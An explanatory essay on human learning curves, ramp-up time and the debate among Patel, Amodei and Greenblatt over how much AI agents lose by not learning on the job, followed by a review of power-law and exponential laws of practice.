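# Human learning curves and ramp-up time, and what they imply for AI agents that do not learn on the job

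## What a learning curve measures and why it matters for AI agents

A learning curve shows how performance changes with accumulated practice, output or time on the job. Psychologists draw such curves for people who repeat a task in a laboratory, economists for new workers, and engineers for factories. Most curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. They are now also used in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), because people get better at a job while they do it, whereas the weights of most AI models stay fixed after release. How much this difference disadvantages a model depends on how much of human output comes from learning on the job.

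Consider a software developer with ten years' experience who joins a team for three months to rebuild an insurance company's billing system. She is good at her trade. On the first morning, however, she does not know where the old system keeps its customer records, which of the failing tests everybody ignores, or whom to ask for access to the payment server. A colleague who has worked on the system for years finishes ten small jobs a week; she finishes four or five in her first week. In the fourth week she finishes seven, and in the last week of the third month between nine and ten. (These are made-up numbers, and real curves are more ragged.)

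Her learning curve is her weekly output plotted against time. The horizontal axis shows her *tenure*, the time spent in the present job or project. Her ten years elsewhere don't count towards it, though they help explain why she began at about four jobs a week rather than one. The *plateau* is the level beyond which further tenure adds little, here ten jobs a week. *Starting productivity* is a newcomer's output on arrival as a fraction of output at the plateau, here 0.4.

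*Ramp-up time* is the time a newcomer needs to reach normal or maximal productivity. The term is imprecise because a curve that flattens gradually has no obvious end. Suppose the developer closes about 63% of the remaining gap to the plateau every five weeks (the curve's *time constant*). She passes 90% of the plateau after nine weeks and 95% after a little more than twelve, and her manager could correctly give either as her ramp-up time.

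The amount of work lost during ramp-up depends on a new hire's starting productivity as well as how long the ramp-up takes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* cites a study by the bank Mellon Financial in which new hires took an average of eight weeks to reach full productivity in clerical jobs, 20 weeks in professional jobs and more than 26 weeks in executive jobs. If two professionals both take 20 weeks and improve in a straight line, one who starts at 80% of full productivity loses the equivalent of two weeks' work, while one who starts at 20% loses eight.

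Starting productivity can be counted in different ways. The same article describes newcomers as a net drain at first, because they draw a salary and take up their co-workers' time without giving much in return. Counted that way, the developer's starting productivity could be zero or lower, if her first four jobs took up at least as much of her colleagues' time as they saved.

### Facts, skill and access

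"Ramp-up" covers several changes that happen at once. The developer learns facts about the project, such as where the records are and which tests to ignore. She also gains skill. After two months of reading billing code, she reads it faster and has a better sense of which changes will break something else. Some of the ramp-up is hardly learning at all. By the third week, an administrator has given her access to the payment server, and the people who run it answer her messages.

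*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017) makes part of this separation for software companies. It says that new hires often need several weeks to match existing employees, and it lists lack of technical skill and unfamiliarity with the process as different possible causes. AI researchers call the factual part "context". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as information that experienced employees use but that neither the task description nor most outside experts could supply. Its example is a maintainer who guesses the cause of a fault from past faults in the same program, and who knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

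The mixture of facts, access and skill behind a worker's improvement matters much more for an AI agent than for a person, who acquires all three together. *The importance of informal learning at work* (de Grip, 2015) argues that much of what people learn comes from doing the work and from colleagues, often as an automatic by-product of the job. Somebody can write facts down and hand them to an agent on the first day, and an administrator can grant access in a minute or refuse it permanently. Skill is harder to pass on in writing, and a skilled worker often cannot say what it consists of. If the developer's rise from four jobs a week to ten came mostly from facts, a good set of notes might replace most of that learning, but if it came mostly from skill, notes would help much less. A learning curve alone cannot show which of these happened, because her weekly output is the same in both cases.

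### What stays fixed in a deployed model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its *weights*. Training sets these numbers. After release they normally stay as they are, whatever the model meets in use, and the usual term for this is *frozen weights*. An AI *agent* is a model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser and run in a loop, so that it takes an action, receives the result and goes on to the next step. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, state the consequence bluntly: an agent that resolves a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow. (They work for a company that makes memory systems for agents, and they are describing agents that lack one.)

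A model can still improve while its weights are frozen. Its *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, holds the instructions, any files the agent has opened and the record of what it has done so far. *In-context learning* is improvement that comes from this material.

In a test from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent must answer 40 questions about a database of product reviews that the designers deliberately made confusing. The column that records whether a review is verified is named "vrf", and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores better the fewer it needs. If the record of earlier questions stays in its context window, it has to discover the rule about cents only once; otherwise it must rediscover the rule each time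 it matters. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false, as also happens to employees.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) repeats a comparison of the context window to short-term memory and of updated weights to long-term memory. The window is limited, old and new experience compete for room in it, and processing its contents takes computation. Changes to the weights persist and take up no room in the window, but they take a lot of computation to make, and a change that helps with one task can harm performance on others. In the paper's experiments, replaying a small model's own past attempts in the window raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% while its weights stayed frozen. It is therefore too strong to say that any agent that keeps a record of its work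 "does not learn on the job".

*Continual learning* means lasting improvement of a deployed model from its own experience, usually by updating the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls its absence one of the biggest obstacles to truly general-purpose models. The problem is partly technical. According to the essay *When Memories Get Good*, attempts to update the weights during use mostly either cause "catastrophic forgetting", where new training overwrites old abilities, or allow only very small updates because a day's work yields so little usable data. The essay suggests relying instead on long context, good summaries and detailed documentation, which is roughly how an office copes with high staff turnover.

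### The improving worker and her twin

The *share of output due to learning* is the fraction of a person's total output on a project lasting weeks or months that would be missing if they had stayed at their starting productivity throughout. An agent that matches the person on the first day and never improves by any route would fall short of the person's total output by the same fraction.

Suppose the developer has a twin who starts an identical project with the same ability. The twin's finished work carries over from day to day, but she never gets faster, so in the sixth month she still finishes four jobs a week. If the developer follows the curve described above, the two compare as follows.

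| Length of project | Jobs finished by the developer | Jobs finished by her twin | Share of output due to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.6 | 4 | 12% |
| One month (four weeks) | 23 | 16 | 32% |
| Six months (26 weeks) | 230 | 104 | 55% |

The twin loses little in the first week because the developer has not yet learned much. The share of output lost then grows with the length of the project, but it can never exceed 60%, because the twin always finishes four jobs a week and the developer finishes at most ten. If both had started at 0.8 of the plateau, the ceiling would be 20%. The loss therefore depends heavily on starting productivity, and ramp-up times are a poor guide to that. For any other case, a short formula gives the share lost from the starting productivity, the time constant and the length of the project.

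The twin isolates one effect and does not represent a real AI agent, which may begin above or below a human newcomer and may recover part of the loss through its context window. Asawa and colleagues apply the same method to machines. They run a system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question, and they call the difference in score the "gain". Because the questions and the model's general ability are the same in both runs, the gain measures the effect of experience.

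### Being slower and being unable to finish

If the twin loses 55% of her output over six months only because she is slower, she could finish as much as the developer by working 2.2 times as fast or 2.2 times as many hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent with the same handicap as the twin could therefore still finish the work before the developer.

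Extra speed does not help with work that a first-day employee cannot do at all. Suppose the new billing system needs a way of recording refunds that fits six older systems, and only someone who understands all six can design it. The developer can do this in her third month, but the twin never can, and with twice the hours she would only produce twice as many designs that fail. If the rest of the project depends on that design, she loses the entire project. The table above does not show this loss because it counts small independent jobs.

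Kwa and colleagues, who work mainly at METR, found both kinds of handicap when they gave real faults from one of their own software repositories to outside contractors and to the maintainers who knew the code. One fault was an error message about a missing file. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and the contractor in 81, and both repairs earned full marks. Another task was a one-line request to correct a statistical procedure. The maintainer took 20 minutes and again earned full marks. The contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1 because the work still needed changes before the team could accept it. Three AI models from 2024 each attempted this task five times and scored zero every time.

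Across the whole set, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. That range comes from a handful of faults in a single repository, and the maintainers may have been better programmers as well as knowing the code better, so it does not cleanly measure how much context helps. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so it is far from certain that they failed because they lacked context.

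The *time horizon* is the standard measure of what agents can finish. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran each agent on the same tasks about eight times, and fitted a curve of the agent's success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from METR's November 2026 update, that the horizon for recent models is about a human working week.

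A model may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on the tasks it always failed would not have helped, just as more hours would not have helped the twin.

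METR also advises reading its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, rather than someone already familiar with the project. The human in the comparison is therefore at the start of the learning curve and has little time to improve. When a task takes a newcomer a month, that month includes the newcomer's own ramp-up, and an agent has to match the result with whatever it can hold in context. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone partly because new hires begin to complete their onboarding and generate economic value at about that point, so an AI with a one-month horizon could perhaps acquire context as an employee does.

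It is less clear what such a horizon would mean in practice, because most months-long human work involves other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job entirely alone. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says there is no right answer, since none of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a human.

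## Three views of how large the handicap is

People who follow AI closely disagree about how much an agent loses by not learning on the job. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, thinks the agent lacks most of what makes an employee worth hiring. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it can make up most of the difference by reading. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that agents fail for other reasons before the lack of learning begins to matter. None of them has measured how much of a worker's output is due to learning. They reason largely from their own work with AI tools. Those tools improved a great deal between June 2025, when Patel set out his view, and the summer of 2026, when he debated Greenblatt.

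### Learning as the source of a worker's value

Patel came to his view by trying to automate part of his own business. By June 2025 he had spent, by his estimate, more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to help produce his podcast. They tidied up automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post online and drafted essays with him passage by passage. These jobs are short and self-contained, and they start and end with text, so they ought to suit a language model very well. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, gave the results five out of ten. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.)

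Patel was bothered more by the model's failure to improve than by its low mark. A human assistant who started at the same standard would learn from his comments and do better the next week. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions, and in his experience that produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in employees. "The reason humans are so useful is not mainly their raw intelligence," he wrote. He attributed their usefulness to building up context, examining their own failures and picking up small efficiencies as they practise.

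Patel illustrates this with the saxophone. A child learns to play by blowing into the instrument, listening to the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has also never played. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, although the notes improve with every student. Patel thinks that users of language models are in the same position as this teacher, because only written instructions carry over from one session to the next. He still held this view in his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*: "I just don't think you can accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes."

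The saxophone example is an extreme case because every student in it starts from nothing. A model trained on a vast number of transcripts and essays is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band. Notes on the set list and the bandleader's habits would help her quite a lot.

Patel's video editors are a better test, because they already knew how to edit when he hired them and what they learned afterwards was particular to his podcast. They noticed many small things themselves and thought about what excites him and what the audience responds to. Patel says they have become extremely good without anybody designing exercises for them. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI editor would, after six months, understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would in the same time. He did not say how good his editors were in their first week, so the example gives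 a length of time but no starting productivity.

Patel accepted that a model can learn during a session. When he wrote essays with one, its first few suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, it began to make good ones, but it lost that grasp of his style when the session ended. He did not trust summaries to preserve what a model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses its record of a long session into a summary, and Patel found that afterwards it would often undo an improvement that had been hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well in fields other than software, where less of the work is text. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had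 told him that existing methods could automate such work within five years.

One reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, objects that a hundred hours is very little compared with the effort somebody could put into such tools, and that the models lose his style between sessions because of how he uses them. This is a fair objection to the evidence, and Patel's scores are also one user's impressions of models that have since been replaced. By February 2026 he was giving models about seven out of ten for picking clips. Each new release had started from a higher level, although the models still did not learn on the job.

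Patel's next essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), relied less on his own tools. It describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel did not dispute that, but he argued that the training would not be worthwhile. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so the model would be useful for only one small task in one laboratory. The biologist has many other such tasks, which change from day to day, and she can learn each one from a few remarks and some practice.

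In the same essay, Patel noted that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon. He accepted that teaching a model a common tool like Excel once costs less than having every customer's copy learn it separately, but he thought people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. He expected a first version of continual learning in 2026 and thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

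### Support from other researchers

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel on the podcast. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) draws on cognitive science and proposes a system that would learn both by observing and by acting, switching between them as needed. The paper focuses on how to build a better learner rather than on what an employer loses without one.

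Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that reading cannot replace learning. He distinguishes information, which somebody needs to keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject. Notes or a longer context window can supply information, but he says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert at 35.

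He supports this with a thought experiment. In it, a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the book. A model produces text one small piece at a time, passing the context through a fixed number of processing layers for each piece. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If training supplied none of these ideas, the model has to build all of them within those few layers, then build them again for the next piece of text. A student's brain changes as she studies the textbook over a month, so a sentence that made no sense to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

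One commenter on the post replied that a model can get around its fixed number of layers by writing explanations for itself and starting from them at the next step. Byrnes answered that such explanations only make the textbook longer. He acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Byrnes's argument is also limited in scope, since it mainly concerns people who spend years building a new field. He thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour software tasks without learning anything new, because the work would consist of recombining familiar ideas. Most projects that last a few months are also like this. But his argument does apply to one common kind of project, work on a company's private code, such as the insurance company's billing system. He expects models to fail more often there, because such code has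 many peculiarities that depend on one another and don't appear on the internet.

### Reading in place of ramp-up

Amodei thinks that Patel's video editor is a solvable case. In the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him when an AI would pick up what his editors know after six months. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable system would look for that knowledge before it started. It would go through the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people say about the podcast online, ask Patel and his staff questions, and then do the job. He thought that one of the main obstacles was operating a computer reliably. Models' scores on a standard test of that ability had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year.

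Amodei's strongest evidence came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that unfamiliarity with users' code was not one of the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the codebase, meaning all of a project's program files, works as an external memory. Amodei argued that this supported his view, because if a model can do the work after reading the codebase, then the codebase contained what the employee needed to learn. A person says that it will take six months to understand the code, he said, and "the model just did it in the context".

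Amodei argued that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any newcomer has, and he thought this alone might make models better than people at everything. In-context learning then lets the model learn what is particular to the job. He described it as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and estimated that a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). He thought training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He was more confident that they would get most of the way there, and that they could generate trillions of dollars in revenue without any continual learning.

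Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. In August 2025, according to Transformer, he had already said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In February, Amodei guessed one to three years for Patel's editor, at about even odds. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) still described continual learning as the next question for the field, and said that researchers mostly treat it as a problem of managing context.

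Complaints are weak evidence on this point, even setting aside that Amodei's company sells Claude Code. Users complain about what annoys them most, and an agent's lack of history with a project could be a large handicap without being what they notice. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and put the overall speed-up at 15% to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

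In the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, the outside contractors had the same repository to read as the maintainers and were still many times slower. So a person who has the record may still be far from knowing what is in it. A model reads much faster, which is central to Amodei's case. But a codebase usually shows what its developers decided and often leaves out why, and Claude Code undid Patel's improvement because the reason for it was missing.

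Patel's main reply was that programming is unusual. "I don't know how many other jobs have that," he said of the codebase, which he thought was why AI had advanced so fast in programming. In most jobs, employers say that a new hire was not much use for the first few months and then became very valuable, but they find it hard to say what the person learned. If they cannot say what it was, they have probably not written it down. Patel's own editors are a less clear case than he suggests, because the published episodes, old edits and audience comments are a record. One could test whether that record is enough to learn his taste from.

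Patel returned to the subject in his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He considers the opposing argument that, since employees are often said to take six months or more to become net productive, those six months could be fitted into a model's context window. He gives several reasons for doubt. Amodei had told him that a model may perform worse when its users give it longer contexts than it saw in training. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, though he adds that he may be reading too much into the remark. Storing a long context also takes an enormous amount of memory. Finally, people learn by compressing their experience into intuitions rather than keeping all of it, and Patel points out that some people who can recall long tables of numbers years later have trouble with abstraction and metaphor.

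Updating the weights would avoid the storage problem, but it needs far more data than one job provides. The code editor Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and keeps learning from use. It learns the same thing from every user, namely which suggestions people accept, and it has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from. A new employee, by contrast, learns how one organisation works from a few months of experience. According to Patel, no online system has yet learned different things for different users in this way.

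As a solution, Patel suggests that at the end of a week's work the developer could train the original model to make the same predictions as the copy that has the whole week in its context. The weights would then hold the useful part of the week without a full transcript. He imagines something like this by the end of 2027. The method only works if the model has already learned the right things in context, so Patel concedes part of Amodei's argument by proposing it. On that view, an agent might do well on a project that fits inside its context window but would lose what it had learned when it moved on to the next one.

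### Other weaknesses that come first

Greenblatt answered Patel's first essay in mid-2025. He agreed with much of it, including the value of learning on the job, but thought that other weaknesses limited the models first in most useful work. At the time, agents working alone on software could not match what a person did in three hours. He blamed this on general confusion and poor handling of work with many steps.

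A person with only three hours for a task gains little from learning along the way, so if an agent fails where that person succeeds, the agent's fixed weights are probably not the reason. This reasoning holds only if the person is also new to the project. A maintainer's 20-minute repair may depend on long familiarity with the code, and an agent could fail at the same task purely because it lacks that familiarity.

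Greenblatt allowed that learning might well be what limits models in Patel's podcast work. But he thought a little extra training on Patel's own examples would probably solve the problem, and that no company had yet made this easy. He also disagreed that such training is fundamentally different from human learning. In his view, people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and models can do the same. He thought models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but that both weaknesses were shrinking.

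He has since revised the part about a few hours. In February and March 2026 he greatly raised his estimates of what agents can do, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). The higher estimates are for software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results a computer can easily check. He put public models' 50% time horizon on these tasks, as of 1 March 2026, at between a month and several years. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected four times. The horizon for 90% success was much shorter.

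The agents get this far by testing their own work. An agent writes a large set of tests, then repeatedly changes the program, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. It can make many bad decisions and still finish, because the tests catch most of them. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was of low quality and he had to remind them of priorities and push them to continue.

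These results weaken the claim that an agent with fixed weights cannot do a long project. They fit Amodei's argument fairly well, since much of what the agents found out remained in the tests and the program, where they could read it again. They also fit Patel's argument, because few jobs outside software come with an automatic test that is easy to run.

Greenblatt still thinks that something other than learning is the main obstacle, but he now describes it differently. In the safety research he tries to automate, he sees the biggest problem as poor "taste" and "judgment", meaning the ability to make sensible decisions when the right one is not obvious. On one AI research task that was hard to improve further, an agent made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing among them. Patel could reply that people acquire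 judgment on the job, but Greenblatt reports that many of the mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew little about the project, so a lack of time on the job cannot explain those. However, he also found that the agents were not very good at using advice, which is much closer to Patel's original complaint.

By the summer of 2026, Greenblatt had a rough estimate of the handicap. He said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that a model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, given an hour with a large codebase, might understand it as well as a person does after a few weeks. It would not match someone who had worked on the codebase for two years, because its understanding grows very quickly and then levels off. Models from about two years earlier might have matched a person's understanding on their first day.

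This estimate would make a large difference to the comparison between the developer and her twin. An agent that worked throughout at the developer's fourth-week pace, seven jobs a week, would finish 182 jobs in six months to her 230 and lose about 21%, where the twin lost 55%. It would also be ahead of her for most of the first month. (Understanding code is only part of producing good work, so this is at best a rough translation.)

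Greenblatt expects the gap to narrow further. Companies can train models in many environments where they have to work out an unfamiliar situation quickly, and he thinks this ability would carry over to real jobs. A model working at the chipmaker TSMC would then learn the engineering through something like a larger version of in-context learning. Patel doubts that the ability would carry over that far, because the smartest people he knows are not very effective in fields they don't understand well. When Greenblatt asked how long those people had had to learn, Patel agreed that experience would make them much better, but took this as support for his point. He added that a very bright graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt thinks that most fields are fairly shallow, and that a good generalist with some time to prepare and practise would do a decent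 job.

Greenblatt and Patel differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and to replace Patel's video editor at around the same time, only a little before Patel's own date of 2032.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about people, so evidence about people can settle some of it. For example, the three differ on how long people take to improve at a job. Patel and Amodei both speak of six months, while Greenblatt compares a few weeks with two years. If most of the improvement comes in the first few weeks, an agent that reads quickly can match most of it on the first day, but if people keep improving for years, the agent falls further behind the longer the job lasts.

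How much people improve matters as much as how long they take, and all three views are vague about it. Patel says new hires are not much use for months, which implies that their productivity starts low. If newcomers instead start close to the plateau, the handicap is small however long the ramp-up takes.

They also disagree about whether earlier experience can replace time in the job. Amodei relies on the breadth of a model's training, and Greenblatt on the shallowness of most fields, so both would expect an experienced worker to need little time in a new place. Patel's macrophage example suggests otherwise, since a biologist trained elsewhere would still have to get used to a new laboratory's slides.

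Amodei, Patel and Byrnes also disagree about whether one worker can pass on what they have learned to another. Amodei thinks a codebase passes on almost all of it, Patel thinks notes cannot pass on skill, and Byrnes thinks even a good textbook fails if the reader lacks the underlying ideas. Workplaces provide evidence on this whenever an experienced employee leaves and a successor takes over the files.

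Finally, the three views differ on how much of the handicap agents already recover through their context windows and notes. Patel's experience in 2025 suggests that they recover a fair amount within a session and lose most of it afterwards. Amodei's phrase "a little weaker" implies that little is left to recover. Greenblatt's estimate, a few weeks' worth of a person's learning, lies between the two.

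## How fast people improve with practice

The formal study of learning curves began in 1899, when two psychologists, Bryan and Harter, published measurements of people learning to send and receive Morse code. Jovanovic (1995) reports that the operators were four or five times as productive after ten months as at the start. If they had levelled off by then, their starting productivity was 0.2 to 0.25 of its long-run level, and a twin who never improved would produce 75% to 80% less in the long run. But a beginner at Morse code is more like Patel's saxophone student than like an experienced developer who joins a new team.

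Most later research took place in laboratories, where a person repeats one task hundreds or thousands of times while an experimenter times each attempt. The times nearly always fall quickly at first and slowly later. Psychologists have argued for decades about the exact shape of this curve. The shape matters here because under one of the two main candidates people finish most of their learning early, while under the other they keep improving for years.

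### The power law and the exponential law

The two candidates are usually written as follows.

Power law: RT = A + B·N^(−c)

Exponential law: RT = A + B·e^(−aN)

RT, the response time, is how long one attempt takes. N is the number of attempts so far. A is the time the task would still take after unlimited practice, and B is the extra time that practice can remove. The constants c and a set the speed of learning, and e is about 2.718.

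The exponential and power laws differ in what fraction of the remaining extra time each attempt removes. Under the exponential law, this fraction is constant. If a is 0.1, every attempt removes about 10% of the extra time left, and the time constant, 1/a, is ten attempts. The developer's curve in the billing example has the same form, with output rising instead of time falling. Under the power law, the fraction is roughly c/N, so it shrinks with practice. If c is 0.3, the tenth attempt removes about 3% of the remaining extra time and the hundredth about 0.3%. Each doubling of practice removes about 19%, but takes twice as many attempts as the doubling before. Wright's law, which describes factory costs, is also a power law.

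The power law was the standard view for about twenty years. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued for it in a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). In one of their examples, a 1926 experiment by Snoddy, people traced a pattern that they could see only in a mirror. In another, an experiment by Seibel, ten lights came on in any of 1,023 combinations, and people had to press the matching buttons, out of ten, as fast as possible. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, results like these fall close to a straight line, as a power law with a small A should. Newell and Rosenbloom compared the two laws on 15 experiments, and the power law fitted better in every one.

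*Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) proposes an explanation, using a computer model applied to Seibel's lights. It suggests that a person learns to treat several lights as a single unit, or chunk. People learn small chunks early because they come up all the time. Learning then slows down because larger chunks, though they save more time, come up rarely.

The best-known evidence that people keep improving for years comes from a study Crossman reported in 1959 of ten women who had worked in a cigar factory for different lengths of time. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019) found in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman* that the women operated cigar-making machines, though later accounts often say they rolled cigars by hand. Even among workers who had made more than ten million cigars, those with more experience were slightly faster. But Crossman was comparing different women, and perhaps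 the faster ones were more likely to stay in the job.

Crossman thought that workers find better methods by chance and keep the ones that save time. As their method improves, a random change is less likely to beat it, so improvements become rare. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated this kind of search and found that both laws fitted the results almost perfectly. A good fit to either law is therefore weak evidence of how someone is learning.

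### How averages mislead

Newell and Rosenbloom fitted their curves to averages over several people. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in *The Power Law Repealed* that the averaging had produced the power law. They reanalyzed 40 data sets, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments, and fitted a power law and an exponential law to each series separately. The exponential law fitted better for most individuals.

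For example, two people might both take 12 seconds to do a task at first and eventually take 2 seconds. The fast learner closes half of the remaining gap in every session and the slow learner closes a tenth, so both follow the exponential law exactly.

| Sessions completed | Fast learner (seconds) | Slow learner (seconds) | Average (seconds) | Share of the average's remaining gap closed in the latest session |
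|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | – |
| 1 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 24% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 19% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 13% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 10% |

Each person's learning rate stays constant, but the average looks like one person whose rate is falling, as the power law predicts. This happens because the fast learner has almost finished after five sessions, so nearly all of the later improvement comes from the slow one. With only two people, the last column settles at 10%, but in a large group with many different rates it can keep falling. If those rates follow a gamma distribution, the average is exactly a power law.

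Researchers later repeated Snoddy's mirror-tracing task with 16 people. According to Rosenbaum and Janczyk, the exponential law fitted the individuals' errors better, while the power law fitted the average better.

The exponential might have won merely because it is more flexible and can bend to fit more kinds of data. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, checked this by reanalysing 17 data sets from the earlier survey with a method that rewards a law for predicting data it has not seen. They also allowed for a slow start, because some people improve very little at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Their *delayed exponential* is

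RT = A + B·(d + 1)/(d + e^(aN))

where d sets the length of the delay. When d is zero, this is the ordinary exponential law. The delayed exponential came out best in 11 of the 17 data sets and the ordinary exponential in four. A power law with a delay won the other two, both of them on mental arithmetic, and the ordinary power law won none.

The choice of law also changes the estimates of a person's first and eventual times. In one of these experiments, people learned a complicated sequence of key presses. For one participant, the exponential law gives a first time of 6.3 seconds and an eventual time of 1.71 seconds. The power law, fitted to the same attempts, gives 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, neither of which is believable. Starting productivity, which is the eventual time divided by the first, is 0.27 under the exponential law and less than 0.01 under the power law. This is a good reason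 to use an exponential when estimating how much of a project's output comes from learning.

The case for the exponential is weaker when somebody is learning several things at once. *Human learning*, by Karl Newell (a different Newell), Mayer-Kress and Liu, treats improvement as the sum of several exponential processes with different time constants, and shows that such a sum can look just like a power law. The mathematics is the same as in the table, but the two columns now stand for two kinds of learning in one person. A new employee may learn where the files are in a few days and how to deal with a difficult customer over a year. Her overall curve would then have a long tail, even if each part were exponential.

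### Plateaus, dips and sudden gains

Both laws describe smooth curves, but individual learners often improve much less regularly. Bryan and Harter noticed that people sometimes stopped improving for a time. Evans and colleagues note that such plateaus tend to disappear in experiments that let people rest and teach them the best method at the start. This suggests that at least some plateaus occur when a person has got as much as they can out of one method and has not yet found a better one.

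Mental arithmetic shows such a change of method clearly. In some experiments, people judge whether statements such as "F + 9 = O" are true (this one is, because O is nine places after F). At first they count through the alphabet. After enough repetitions they remember the answer, which is much faster. Evans and colleagues report sudden drops in response time in 71% of the learning series in data of this kind from Rickard. In about half of all series, people also sometimes went back to the slow method, and the delayed exponential could not describe those series properly.

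Something similar happens with multiplication problems such as 45 × 27. Experimenters asked people before each answer whether they would calculate it or recall it. Separate curves for calculating and recalling fitted a person's response times better than a single curve did. Much of the improvement came from switching from calculating to recalling.

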